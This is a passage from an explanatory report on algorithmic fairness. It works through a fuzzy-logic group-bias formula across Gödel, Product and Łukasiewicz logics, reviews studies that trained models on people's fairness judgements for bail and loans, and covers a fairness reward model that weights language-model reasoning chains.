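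A team that leaves out the causal model still makes a choice about income. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) avoids causal graphs by matching credit applicants from different groups who have similar merits, to check whether the explanations for their results are consistent. A team that measured E this way would compare Amina with a local who also earns about 35,000 and find a difference of 0.10. This would leave out the effect through income, although nobody had decided that it shouldn't count.

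A team that can't agree on one causal model can calculate E under several. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) notes that the true causal model generally can't be validated, and cites earlier work that recommends aiming for approximate fairness across the plausible ones. In the loan example, the three beliefs about income give values of E from 0.10 to 0.26. If the bank has agreed to change its program whenever discrimination exceeds 0.05, it must act whichever belief is right. With a limit of 0.20, the decision depends on how much being an immigrant affects income, and the team would learn more from research on local wages than from further ratings.

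## Putting the learned value into the fairness formula

Whether it comes from a simple formula, a network or a causal model, the truth value of discrimination is only one input to the verdict on fairness. The verdict also depends on the truth value of group membership, the choice of logic and any special condition the designers add. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos combine all of these in one line:

group bias = s ⋆ e ⋆ f

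The star stands for "and" in the chosen logic, s and e are the truth values of group membership and discrimination, and f is the truth value of the extra condition. If there is no extra condition, f is 1.

The requirements on imbalance described earlier limit group bias to s ⋆ e. As f rises from 0 to 1, the formula takes every value between 0 and this limit, so it can match any definition of imbalance that meets the requirements. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos call s ⋆ e the worst-case bias. If it is 0, the system is fair under every definition that meets the requirements.

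### One case in three logics

In their worked example, the protected group makes up 5% of the population, so s is 0.05, and the network trained on the five invented cases returns 0.19 for discrimination. Without an extra condition, the three logics give these results:

| Logic | Calculation | Group bias | Fairness (strong negation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(0.05, 0.19) | 0.05 | 0 |
| Product | 0.05 × 0.19 | 0.0095 | 0 |
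| Łukasiewicz | max(0.05 + 0.19 − 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The same ratings and the same network give "completely unfair" in two logics and "completely fair" in the third. The choice of logic can affect the result more than anything the panel said about discrimination, so the panel should help choose it.

### Letting the panel choose the logic

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos propose that stakeholders choose a logic by how the truth of a conjunction should fall as more uncertain statements are added. But the fairness formula joins only two statements, or three with an extra condition, so people's views on pairs are more relevant than their views on long chains. The conjunction of two half-true statements is 0 in Łukasiewicz logic, 0.25 in Product logic and 0.5 in Gödel logic.

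It would be more direct to ask about firms. Suppose the panel has already agreed on these values for s and e:

| Firm | s | e | Gödel bias | Product bias | Łukasiewicz bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.5 |

Someone who sees no group bias at firm A is reasoning in line with Łukasiewicz logic. Someone who thinks firm C is no worse than firm B is closer to Gödel logic, and someone who thinks C is 1.5 times as bad as B is closer to Product logic. Some people's answers will fit none of the three, which is useful for the team to know before choosing a logic.

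A team can also choose a logic by its consequences. With strong negation, only Łukasiewicz logic lets a system be partly fair, and a panel can easily say whether it wants that. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos accept such criteria but warn against making the selection too complicated.

Engineers, however, often choose operators that make training easier. Greco and colleagues found that the choice of operators strongly affected their fairness results, and settled on the Product "and", the Gödel "implies" and 1 − x for "not" because this mixture trained best. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, likewise got their largest improvements from mixtures that no longer obey the usual laws of logic. In *Which Fuzzy Logic Is the Best*, Kreinovich and Nguyen argue that the best logic depends on what one wants to optimise. Ease of training is a poor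 criterion here, because a team can train its network on ratings of discrimination before choosing a logic.

### How much of the model's error gets through

A network's output of 0.19 might easily be off by 0.05. The next table shows how group bias changes if e is really 0.14 or 0.24, first for the small group in the example and then for a case where s is 0.9.

| Logic | s | e = 0.14 | e = 0.19 | e = 0.24 |
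|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.0095 | 0.012 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gödel | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.9 | 0.126 | 0.171 | 0.216 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

For the small group, the error has no effect under Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic, but only because their results don't depend on the network's output in this range. Product logic passes on a twentieth of the error, but the bias is so small that the error still amounts to 26% of it, the same proportion as in e. When s is 0.9, Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic pass on the whole error.

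The slopes that van Krieken and colleagues calculated for the three operators explain the pattern. If e changes slightly, the output of the Gödel operator changes by the same amount when e is below s and does not change when e is above s. The output of the Łukasiewicz operator changes by the same amount as e when e is above 1 − s and does not change when e is below that. The output of the product operator always changes by s times the change in e.

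As e rises from 0 to 1, group bias rises from 0 to s in all three logics, so on average each passes on the same fraction, s, of a change in e. The logics differ only in where the network has to be accurate. When s is 0.05, the network must be accurate for values of e below 0.05 in Gödel logic and above 0.95 in Łukasiewicz logic, and a panel could choose its example cases accordingly.

The value of s can be wrong too. *On robustness of fuzzy logics*, a paper from 1993, shows that the minimum, Gödel's "and", is the most robust in the worst case. If both inputs are off by at most 0.05, the minimum is off by at most 0.05, whereas the Łukasiewicz result can be off by 0.10. For instance, raising s from 0.9 to 0.95 and e from 0.19 to 0.24 increases group bias by 0.05 in Gödel logic, 0.057 in Product logic and 0.10 in Łukasiewicz logic. Averaged over all possible inputs, however, Product logic is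 the most robust.

Disagreement within the panel adds another error, because a network trained on squared error learns the average rating. Suppose s is 0.5 and half the panel rates discrimination at 0.2 and the other half at 0.8. In Product logic, group bias is 0.25 whether one averages the ratings first or the results afterwards. In Gödel logic, averaging the ratings first gives 0.5, while averaging the separate results gives 0.35. In Łukasiewicz logic, averaging first lowers the bias instead and can reduce it to zero, as an earlier example showed.

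The slopes would matter even more if a team trained its network on ratings of overall bias. Training passes corrections back through the formula, and no correction reaches the network where the slope is 0. The Łukasiewicz "and" has a slope of 0 for half of possible input pairs. For s = 0.05, the network would learn nothing from cases where its output was below 0.95. This is another reason to have the panel rate discrimination directly.

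### The tolerance in Łukasiewicz logic

In Łukasiewicz logic, the worst-case bias is 0 whenever e + s − 1 is at most 0, or in other words when

e ≤ 1 − s

The right-hand side is the truth value of "one does not encounter members of the group". Krasanakis and Papadopoulos think this justifies the thresholds that people usually pick by convention. Stakeholders can argue about what "encountering" a group member means, and their answer determines the tolerance.

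However, the tolerances can be very large. Women submitted a fifth of the applications to the hiring firm discussed earlier, so if s is their share of applicants, the tolerance is 0.8. If e is the difference in acceptance rates, the firm could accept 80% of the men and none of the women and still count as completely fair. In the worked example, where s is 0.05, the tolerance is 0.95. A team would need an s of 0.8 to get the familiar 20% tolerance.

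An extra condition loosens the test further, because bias is then 0 whenever s + e + f is at most 2. The share of all possible combinations of values that give a bias of 0 rises from half with two statements to five sixths with three.

The other two logics also discount small groups, though less abruptly. Under all three, s ⋆ e is never larger than s, so the measured bias for a group with s = 0.05 can't exceed 0.05, even if the system rejects all its members. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, criticise an existing fairness measure on the same grounds. That measure multiplies the gap between a group's acceptance rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population. In their example, a system gives the favourable outcome to 80% of the majority and 10% of the minority. The measure is 0.175 if the minority is half the population and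 0.033 if it is a twentieth, although each minority member has the same 10% chance in both cases.

Foulds and colleagues argue that a fairness definition should protect minorities in particular, since they often suffer most from discrimination. They acknowledge that weighting by size helps guarantee that a result will hold for new data. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) illustrates the problem with omitting the weight. Suppose a program sorts people into two equal clusters and one subgroup has a single member. That person can be in only one cluster, so the subgroup's distribution is as far from an even split as it can be, however well the program works. Multiplying that distance by the subgroup's share, 1/n for n people, stops this one person from deciding the result.

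These arguments concern different problems. A small sample makes a gap uncertain, but it doesn't make discrimination against a small group less serious. It would therefore be better to deal with sample size separately and let s represent something other than a head count. It could represent how far society sets the group apart, and Krasanakis and Papadopoulos suggest that this value could be the same for all members of the group. If s is 1, group bias equals e in all three logics and the Łukasiewicz tolerance disappears.

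### Why a network's verdict is always "unfair"

Gödel and Product logic have the opposite problem, because under their strong negation a system is fair only if its group bias is exactly 0. (The terminology varies: van Krieken and colleagues use "strong negation" for 1 − x, which is weak negation here.)

A sigmoid output never reaches 0, so whenever s is above 0, group bias is too, and worst-case fairness is 0. This holds for every firm and every set of ratings, so the panel's ratings don't affect the verdict. The only exceptions come from rounding. At ordinary computer precision, a sigmoid's output becomes 0 once its input falls below about −100, which would switch the verdict from completely unfair to completely fair.

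Multiplying the output by a factor that reaches 0 when the acceptance rates are equal, as suggested earlier, makes a fair verdict possible but rare, because real rates are seldom exactly equal. For example, if 41 women and 160 men apply, the rates can match only if the program accepts everybody or nobody. The negation is therefore too strict for real data, even with a perfect network.

### Reporting bias or adding a threshold

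The simplest remedy, which Krasanakis and Papadopoulos recommend, is to report group bias and postpone the negation. A developer can then see whether a new version of the program has improved, but a bank or a court can't tell from a group bias of 0.0095 whether to act. The figure also depends on s, so it is hard to compare between groups of different sizes.

Weak negation turns the bias into a graded score for "not biased". In the worked example, the score is 0.95 in Gödel logic, 0.9905 in Product logic and 1 in Łukasiewicz logic. In the first two logics, the system is therefore both partly biased and partly unbiased, which strong negation was supposed to prevent. The score also makes systems that deal with small groups look less biased than they are, since it can't fall below 0.95 when s is 0.05.

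Krasanakis and Papadopoulos combine the scores of several groups with a logical "and". If the biases are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, the combined score is 0.80 in Gödel logic, 0.68 in Product logic and 0.65 in Łukasiewicz logic. Taking the lowest score instead would give 0.80 in every logic. This corresponds to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which judges an arrangement by how it treats those who are worst off. With strong negation in Gödel or Product logic, even a tiny network output for one group would make the whole system count as unfair.

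The remaining option is a threshold. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos give a Product logic expression for f that is 0 when e is below a chosen tolerance and 1 when it is above. With a tolerance of 0.05, a network output of 0.001 gives a bias of 0 and full fairness, while an output of 0.051 gives a fairness of 0. This lets systems pass, but it brings back the abrupt jump that graded statements were meant to avoid.

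The tolerance in the expression needs a justification, and one suggestion is numerical imprecision. For a learned predicate, the natural tolerance would be the network's error on held-back cases that the panel rated 0. If the network's outputs for these cases range up to 0.04, an output of 0.04 isn't good evidence of discrimination. But under this rule, a network with larger errors would allow more discrimination. The team should set the largest acceptable tolerance before training and reject any network that needs a larger one.

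Statistical tests offer another justification. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) objects both to fixed thresholds, which treat a subgroup of 10 people like one of 10,000, and to weighting by size, which plays down unfairness to small groups. It proposes reporting a violation only when the gap is larger than chance would plausibly produce. For the hiring firm, with 12 of 40 women and 64 of 160 men accepted, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.24, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time even if the program treated both groups alike. That is too often to report a violation under this approach. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the p-value would be about 0.0002.

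*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* presents this threshold as no longer arbitrary, because it follows from the test and its significance level. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos object to tests in general that the significance level is itself arbitrary, and would rather let stakeholders judge the p-value as a measure of discrimination. They are right that the level is arbitrary, but a p-value would make a poor truth value for E because it depends on both the size of the gap and the number of applicants. With enough applicants, even a gap that no panel member minds will be statistically significant. A test can show whether there is a gap to discuss, but the panel still has to rate how bad it is.

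### The business necessity clause

The worked example doesn't stop at s = 0.05 and e = 0.19. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos add a predicate B, "business necessity", which is supposed to excuse some unequal treatment. They write the extra condition as

f = not ((B and S) implies E)

with strong negation. They set B at 10% when they introduce the example and at 30% when they list the inputs for the calculation, then use 10% in the calculation itself. This makes no difference. In Gödel logic, "B and S" is min(0.10, 0.05), or 0.05, and would be 0.05 for 30% as well. Since 0.05 is less than 0.19, the implication is fully true and its negation f is 0. Group bias is then also 0, and fairness is 1.

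Krasanakis and Papadopoulos notice that fairness is 1 for any business necessity above 0. They conclude that the predicate may be highly contentious and that people should examine such definitions critically. However, the fault lies in the clause, because a business necessity of 0 also gives a fairness of 1. An implication from a completely false statement is fully true, so f is again 0.

No input can produce any other verdict. If e is 0, there is no bias. If e is above 0, the implication in Gödel logic equals either 1 or e, so it is above 0 and its strong negation is 0. Changing the logic wouldn't help, because in all three logics "X implies E" is at least as true as E, so f is at most the strong negation of E. Group bias is then at most "E and not E", which is always 0 under strong negation.

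The example therefore never tests the learned value, because the firm would still have been completely fair if the network had returned 0.99 for discrimination. Without the clause, the firm would have been completely unfair in Gödel logic for any output above 0. The imaginary stakeholders' wish for a lasting kernel of truth suggests Product logic instead, but the clause would have made fairness 1 there too.

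A simpler condition would let business necessity reduce the bias without erasing it. If f is 1 − b, where b is the truth value of business necessity, Product logic gives 0.05 × 0.19 × 0.9, or about 0.0086, for b = 0.10. If discrimination were 0.99, the result would be about 0.045, so the network's output would affect the result again. In Gödel logic, this condition would not change the example's result until b exceeded 0.95, because the result is the smallest of the three values. A team can catch most such surprises by testing a new clause with e at 0.01 and at 0.99 before showing it to anybody.

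## What happened when models were trained on people's judgements

The fairness formula can be no better than the truth values put into it, and a learned E has still been demonstrated only on the five invented cases. The closest tests with real people come from three early studies, published between 2018 and 2023. Participants judged which facts a court may use, how likely defendants were to reoffend, and whether loan decisions were fair, but they did not rate discrimination itself.

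### Which facts may a court use?

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 Americans about COMPAS, the risk tool described earlier. The COMPAS questionnaire covers much more than a defendant's criminal record, including school grades, friends' arrests and whether a hungry person has a right to steal. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information in bail decisions. They also rated eight properties of the information, such as its relevance. Of the respondents, 196 were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and 380 were recruited through a survey firm. The survey firm's group was closer to the US population in education and politics.

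The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each of the eight property ratings by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues counted fairness ratings of 1 to 3 as "unfair" and 4 to 7 as "fair". They trained the model on a random half of the data, tested it on the other half, and repeated this five times. It predicted 88% of the crowdworkers' verdicts and 87% of the other group's.

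Always guessing "fair" would have been right for 57% of the crowdworkers' judgements, and guessing the majority verdict on each kind of information for about 72%. The model did better because its inputs included each person's ratings of the eight properties. This limits its use as a template for a learned predicate, since someone must answer eight questions before the model can predict the answer to a ninth. A predicate that gives everybody the same yes-or-no verdict on a kind of information can't match more than about 72% of these judgements, because people disagree. The training and test halves also covered the same ten kinds of information, so the accuracy figures don't show how well the model would predict judgements about an eleventh.

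The researchers fitted a similar model to both samples, with an extra term for each person, to see which properties mattered. The table shows the factor by which one more point on a property multiplies the odds of a "fair" verdict (the chance of "fair" divided by the chance of "unfair").

| Property of the information | Odds of "fair" multiplied by |
|---|---|
| It is relevant to the decision | 2.47 |
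| It can cause the person to breach bail | 1.29 |
| It can be assessed reliably | 1.27 |
| The person can change it by choice | 1.18 |
| It is private | 0.95 |
| Using it can cause a vicious cycle | 0.84 |
| Using it can harm legally protected groups | 0.95 (not significant) |
| It can result from membership of a protected group | 1.03 (not significant) |

If someone is 50% likely to say "fair", one more point of relevance raises this to 71%. The only two properties without a significant effect are about discrimination, which E is supposed to measure. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues don't expect the same weights to hold in other settings, and none of the ten kinds of information directly recorded race or gender, but a model that predicts these verdicts well has still learned little about discrimination.

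### Do the predictions reflect degrees?

The model saw only "fair" or "unfair" during training, but its probabilities also follow the strength of people's opinions. The next table groups the crowdworkers' 1,960 judgements by the rating they gave. (The published figures are probabilities of the correct verdict, converted here into probabilities of "fair".)

| Person's rating | Judgements | Wrong predictions | Average predicted probability of "fair" |
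|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unfair) | 391 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 249 | 16% | 0.22 |
| 3 | 195 | 36% | 0.40 |
| 4 (neutral) | 136 | 33% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 321 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 6 | 280 | 4% | 0.91 |
| 7 (fair) | 388 | 1% | 0.98 |

On average, the probabilities rise at every step of the scale, which is encouraging for learning a graded predicate. Individual predictions are much rougher. At ratings of 3 and 4, the probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.3, and about a third fall on the wrong side of 0.5. This model is least reliable in the middle of the scale, where a truth value should be more informative than a yes or no. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that people who give neutral ratings may have no clear reasoning for a model to find.

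### Disagreement about properties or about weights

Crowdworkers disagreed far more about some kinds of information than others. Almost all of them (95%) thought it was fair to use current charges, but only 46% thought it was fair to use personality, while 44% thought it was unfair and 10% were neutral. People might disagree because they see the information's properties differently or because they weigh those properties differently.

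To find out which, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues trained one model, with the same weights for everybody, and applied it to property ratings held out of the training. Its predictions could therefore differ between people only because their property ratings differed. The predictions disagreed about as much as the real verdicts, and on the same kinds of information. The model was also at least 80% accurate for more than 85% of the crowdworkers. The researchers conclude that people mostly weigh the properties in the same way but disagree about the properties themselves, especially the causal ones. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), agreement on the two properties about discrimination was below 0.2 for every kind of information. This supports the earlier suggestion to calculate E under several causal models when panel members disagree about causes.

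The conclusion depends on people rating the properties as facts, separately from their verdict. Albach (2021), in *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, found reason to doubt that they rate relevance this way. Albach repeated the survey with 485 crowdworkers and extended it from bail to child protection, hospital care, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. Without neutral ratings, the model was right 82.6% of the time for bail, compared with 90.5% in the original. Accuracy in the other areas ranged from 77.7% for unemployment aid to 87.6% for loans. Models trained in one area and tested in the other five still averaged about 80%, so the weights seem to carry over from one area to another.

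However, relevance alone usually predicted the verdicts as well as all eight properties together, and Albach found the same in the 2018 data. Some people may have used "relevant" to mean "fair", or to mean that the information would make decisions more accurate. Albach therefore ran another survey, in which 585 people rated whether the information would increase accuracy instead of whether it was relevant. The model with all eight properties then predicted verdicts less well in every area except hospital care, which suggests that some people had used "relevant" to mean "fair". But expected accuracy was still the best single predictor in most areas, so many others had probably meant accuracy.

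To the extent that "relevant" means "fair", the model predicts an opinion from the same opinion, and a disagreement about fairness looks like a disagreement about a property. The accuracy figures are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that people weigh the properties alike. A team that learns E should check each input for this problem, for example by testing whether the answer to one question is almost enough to predict the rating.

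### Learning who counts as similar

Another way to use people's ratings is to learn how similar two individuals are, so that a system can treat similar people alike. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, recruited 29 Americans who had served on a jury. They kept the answers of the 20 who passed the attention checks and took at least 45 minutes. Each participant saw the same 200 defendants, rated on a five-point scale how likely each defendant was to commit another crime within two years, and decided whether to grant bail.

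The researchers looked for a distance of this form:

d(x, y)² = (x − y)ᵀ M (x − y)

Here x and y are two defendants' lists of features, and M is a table of weights that the computer learns. Suppose M gives a weight of 4 to prior convictions, a weight of 1 to age in decades, and no weight to combinations of the two. Two defendants who differ by one conviction are then 2 apart, and two who differ by a decade in age are 1 apart. Wang and colleagues tried three methods of learning M:

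- Large Margin Nearest Neighbor (LMNN) pulls defendants with the same rating together and pushes those with other ratings out of the neighbourhood.
- Mahalanobis Metric for Clustering (MMC) treats pairs with equal ratings as similar and all other pairs as dissimilar, then spreads out the dissimilar pairs while keeping the similar ones close.
- Least Squared-residual Metric Learning (LSML) uses triplets, such as "a defendant rated 2 is closer to one rated 3 than to one rated 5".

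LMNN and MMC ignore the order of the ratings, so they treat a 1 as equally different from a 2 and a 5. LSML takes the order into account.

The researchers trained each method on 140 randomly chosen defendants and tested it on the other 60, repeating this ten times. In one test, they predicted a defendant's rating from the ratings of the five nearest defendants. The learned distances did only slightly better than an ordinary straight-line distance or one with a standard correction for correlated features. In the other test, they checked how often each distance put triplets in the right order, and the learned distances were clearly better.

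Wang and colleagues show these results in a chart, but they give numbers for a similar test of LSML in which the rater was a consistent computer program, the COMPAS risk-scoring tool. The straight-line distance put 40% of triplets in the wrong order, and the learned distances put 38% or 39% in the wrong order. Guessing would get 50% wrong. The improvement is smaller than the stated uncertainty in each figure. With triplets whose scores were further apart, the error was 35% for the straight-line distance and 30% or 31% for the learned ones.

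The bigger problem is that participants were asked to rate the risk of reoffending. The method therefore learns which defendants seem similarly risky, but two people with the same risk don't necessarily deserve the same treatment. If participants guessed the risk partly from a defendant's demographics, the learned distance would include demographic differences as if they were good reasons to distinguish between people. The payment also encouraged accurate prediction, because participants gained ten cents for each bail decision that matched whether the defendant was recorded as reoffending and lost ten cents for each that didn't. Their bail decisions show that risk alone doesn't determine what should happen to a defendant. Among defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, one participant granted bail to 76.5%, while others granted it to none.

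Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn the same kind of distance using only comparisons like Ilvento's (is A more like B or C?). Their method allows for wrong answers, which it assumes are more common when the two distances are nearly equal:

P(the answer is C) = exp(d²(A, B)) / [exp(d²(A, B)) + exp(d²(A, C))]

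If the squared distance is 1 from A to B and 2 from A to C, the person wrongly chooses C 27% of the time. Olson and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the true distance as the number of individuals grows. Classifiers they trained to be fair by the estimated distance were almost equally fair by the true distance, with differences below 1%.

However, a computer generated all the answers from this formula, so the experiments don't show that people answer this way. For the artificial data, with 120 individuals, it generated answers to half of all possible questions, or about 840,000. A person taking ten seconds per question would need more than 2,300 hours to answer that many.

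### Retraining a loan model on marked decisions

In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (2023), Taka, Nakao and colleagues gave 58 people without an AI background 20 minutes to review a model's decisions on loan applications. Participants could choose from 1,000 applications, mark each decision as fair or unfair, and change how much weight the model gave to features such as income.

The model was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and the researchers had trained it on 70,000 past applications. They then added the marked decisions to the training data and retrained it. They first reversed any decision that a participant had marked unfair, so a rejected applicant became an example of someone to accept. They tried this with all the marks, with only the "unfair" marks, and with all the marks plus the participants' feature weights. Each time, they built one shared model from everybody's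 feedback and a personal model for each participant.

The table shows the shared model before and after retraining on the "unfair" marks alone. The demographic parity ratio is prule extended to more than two groups. Equal opportunity difference compares how often each group's creditworthy applicants get loans, and average odds difference also compares how often applicants who aren't creditworthy get them. Predictive parity difference compares how often the model is right about the people it accepts from each group.

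| Measure (ideal value) | Gender | Marital status | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity ratio (1) | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.65 → 0.68 | 0.46 → 0.47 |
| Equal opportunity difference (0) | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.23 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.38 |
| Average odds difference (0) | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.43 → 0.43 |
| Predictive parity difference (0) | 0.02 → 0.03 | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.07 → 0.08 |

Before rounding, the first three measures improved for all three attributes and the fourth worsened for all three. With the other two kinds of feedback, demographic parity and equal opportunity again improved throughout, results for average odds were mixed, and predictive parity worsened for gender and age. The Theil index, which measures how unequally a model spreads benefits across individuals, worsened every time. Accuracy fell from 66.6% to between 65.0% and 66.1%.

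The personal models improved less on average, and the effects differed between participants. With "unfair" marks alone, almost every personal model improved the average odds difference for gender, but most worsened it for marital status and age. The demographic parity ratio for gender fell in about a quarter of the personal models. Participants' age, gender and ethnicity did not explain these differences.

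In a second study, Taka and colleagues showed 66 new participants the effects of their feedback by retraining a personal model after each answer and displaying its demographic parity ratio and average odds difference. When the researchers later combined all the "unfair" marks in a shared model, both measures improved for marital status but worsened for gender and age. The demographic parity ratio for age fell from 0.68 to 0.63, and adding the participants' feature weights lowered it to 0.53.

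The average odds difference for age worsened by 13% in the shared model but improved by 5% on average in the personal ones. So pooling people's feedback can have the opposite effect to following each person's feedback separately. Taka and colleagues note that everyone saw the applications in the same order, so many participants marked the same ones, and their marks may have conflicted.

Taka and colleagues consider the approach promising, but a better score on a fairness measure doesn't show that a model has learned what people think. In the second study, 31 participants said that people should get the same treatment whether or not the law protects them. The researchers interpreted this as counterfactual fairness, which was not on the screen. In the first study, more participants changed the weight of car ownership than of any other feature. Many of the improvements were only one or two percent,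 so it would also help to know how much the measures change when a computer marks decisions at random.

### Language models as stand-ins for a panel

Recent work with lay participants, such as the credit-rating study by Luo and colleagues, often describes their choices without fitting a model to them. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) went further by comparing language models with people and then training two of the models on the people's answers. The data came from an earlier experiment in which 150 people each answered ten questions about dividing treasure among four pirates. Each person learned what ten items were worth to them and which ones they would get. Some then said whether their share was acceptable, while others chose to keep it or swap it for another pirate's.

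Without training on these answers, seven language models agreed with individual people between 55% and 67% of the time. Phi-4, a small model, agreed most often, and the much newer GPT-5.6-Terra agreed 61% of the time. Agreement was highest for very small and very large shares, where people also agree with each other. As in the bail survey, the cases in the middle were the hardest to predict.

Training on the answers helped little. Phi-4 improved on the question about acceptable shares, but only by repeating the most common answer, without learning to separate fair shares from unfair ones. The accuracy of the other model, Gemma-3, fell by more than 40% on the question about swapping. Han and colleagues conclude that the data set is too small. Its 1,500 answers cover 372 questions, so only about four people answered each one, which is too few to show how opinions are distributed.

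The wording of the question also greatly affected people's answers. They said 73% of shares were acceptable when asked, but kept only 31% when offered a swap. The researchers treated both responses as judgements that the share was fair. A model trained on answers to one question would often mispredict answers to the other, so a team learning E should use the same wording for its training and test cases.

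### Whose judgements, and how many

None of these studies shows that a model can learn graded ratings of discrimination and apply them to new cases. The bail survey comes closest. Its model put people's ratings in roughly the right order, but only with each person's own property ratings as inputs.

People may also agree more easily on the order than on the level. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020) asked 329 Americans how fair it was to use each of eight kinds of information in bail decisions. People on the left and right ranked them in the same order, but people on the left generally rated their use as less fair. People with personal experience of similar decisions also gave different ratings from those without it. A model could handle these differences by using the same weights for everybody and adding a separate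 constant for each person or group. But the fairness formula needs a level as well as an order, so somebody must still decide whose constant to use, however many answers are collected.

The bail model learned eight weights and a constant from about 980 of the crowdworkers' judgements. Each judgement came with eight property ratings, so this took about 8,800 answers, or 90 each from 98 people. A model with so few weights could probably be trained on fewer answers, but none of the three early studies reports how accuracy changes with fewer people. For the language models, 1,500 answers were not enough.

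Taka and colleagues have published their participants' feedback, so others could run the most useful missing test without recruiting anyone. They could train a model on some of each person's judgements and check whether it predicts which of the remaining decisions that person called unfair. Repeating this with smaller and smaller training sets would give a first estimate of how many answers a panel needs to provide.

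## A fairness scorer trained on 255,000 labelled reasoning steps

A team that can't recruit enough people could ask a language model for the labels instead. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, did this on a scale that no panel could match. They trained a Fairness Reward Model, which reads a piece of reasoning and returns a score between 0 and 1, where higher means fairer. (A reward model is a network that scores another model's output. Most score general quality, and 12 of the 16 that *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested preferred gender stereotypes.)

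The work differs from what Krasanakis and Papadopoulos proposed. The labels are yes or no rather than graded, and they come from a language model, not from people affected by the decisions. The score feeds into a weighted vote instead of a logical formula. E describes the gap between two groups' acceptance rates, whereas the scorer is given only a language model's reasoning about a single case.

### From benchmark questions to a scorer

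Language models often answer more accurately if they first write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought. Taking the most common answer from many chains for the same question can improve accuracy further. But if many chains contain the same stereotype, a majority vote will not remove it. Hall and colleagues wanted to keep the vote and give biased chains less weight.

The examples of biased reasoning come from answers to 4,395 questions in the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which covers 11 kinds of social bias. Many of the questions give too little information to choose between two people, so the right answer is that one can't tell. Four Llama models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, wrote chains of reasoning for the questions, totalling 255,000 steps.

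OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then labelled every step, with instructions to look for stereotypes, assumptions about people based on their group, and bias or preconceptions towards a group. It marked 53,500 steps (21%) as biased and 201,500 as unbiased. A person would need about 700 hours to label them all at ten seconds per step.

The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on these labels with cross-entropy, which took about two hours on four graphics processors. Because the labels are yes or no, the output estimates the probability that GPT-4o-mini would call a step unbiased, rather than how unbiased the step is. A mild stereotype that GPT-4o-mini always flags should therefore score as low as a severe one.

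One reasoning chain for a BBQ question ended in the unsupported conclusion that a line cook was the lazy person. The scorer gave 0.10 to the step in which line cooks were said to procrastinate more, perhaps, and 0.66 to the chain overall. A chain ending in the answer that there wasn't enough information got 0.95. On BBQ questions kept out of training, weighting the votes by these scores raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points over a simple majority vote.

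### Weighting the votes

A chain's score r is the average of its step scores. Its weight in the vote is:

weight = exp(r / τ) / (sum of exp(r / τ) over all chains)

The temperature τ (tau) sets how much fairness counts. A high temperature gives all chains nearly equal weight, while a very low one gives almost all the weight to the highest-scoring chain. Hall and colleagues used 32 chains and a temperature of 0.2 for Llama models.

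They print two chains about the same defendant in the COMPAS data. The second chain argues partly from the reoffending rates of the defendant's demographic group. If these two were the only votes, the calculation would be:

| | Chain 1 | Chain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Low risk | High risk |
| Step scores | 0.97, 0.94, 0.90, 0.92 | 0.41, 0.89, 0.89, 0.60 |
| Chain score r | 0.931 | 0.6987 |
| exp(r / 0.2) | 105.1 | 32.9 |
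| Weight | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The first chain counts about 3.2 times as much as the second. In a vote of 32 chains with these two scores, "low risk" would therefore win with eight chains but lose with seven. At a temperature of 0.8, the weights would be 0.57 and 0.43. At 0.01, the first chain would count about 12 billion times as much.

A high score doesn't mean the reasoning is accurate. The step in the first chain that calls the defendant a juvenile scored 0.90, even though the second chain gives the defendant's age as 21.

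Averaging also lets harmless steps hide a biased one. If the second chain had ten more steps that each scored 0.90, its overall score would rise from 0.70 to 0.84, even though the argument about race would be the same. One could instead treat "every step is unbiased" as a conjunction, as in the fairness formula. Gödel logic would then give the two chains 0.90 and 0.41, the scores of their worst steps, and extra harmless steps would make no difference. Product logic would give 0.75 and 0.20, but it would also lower the score of any long chain.

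### Smaller gaps, with one exception

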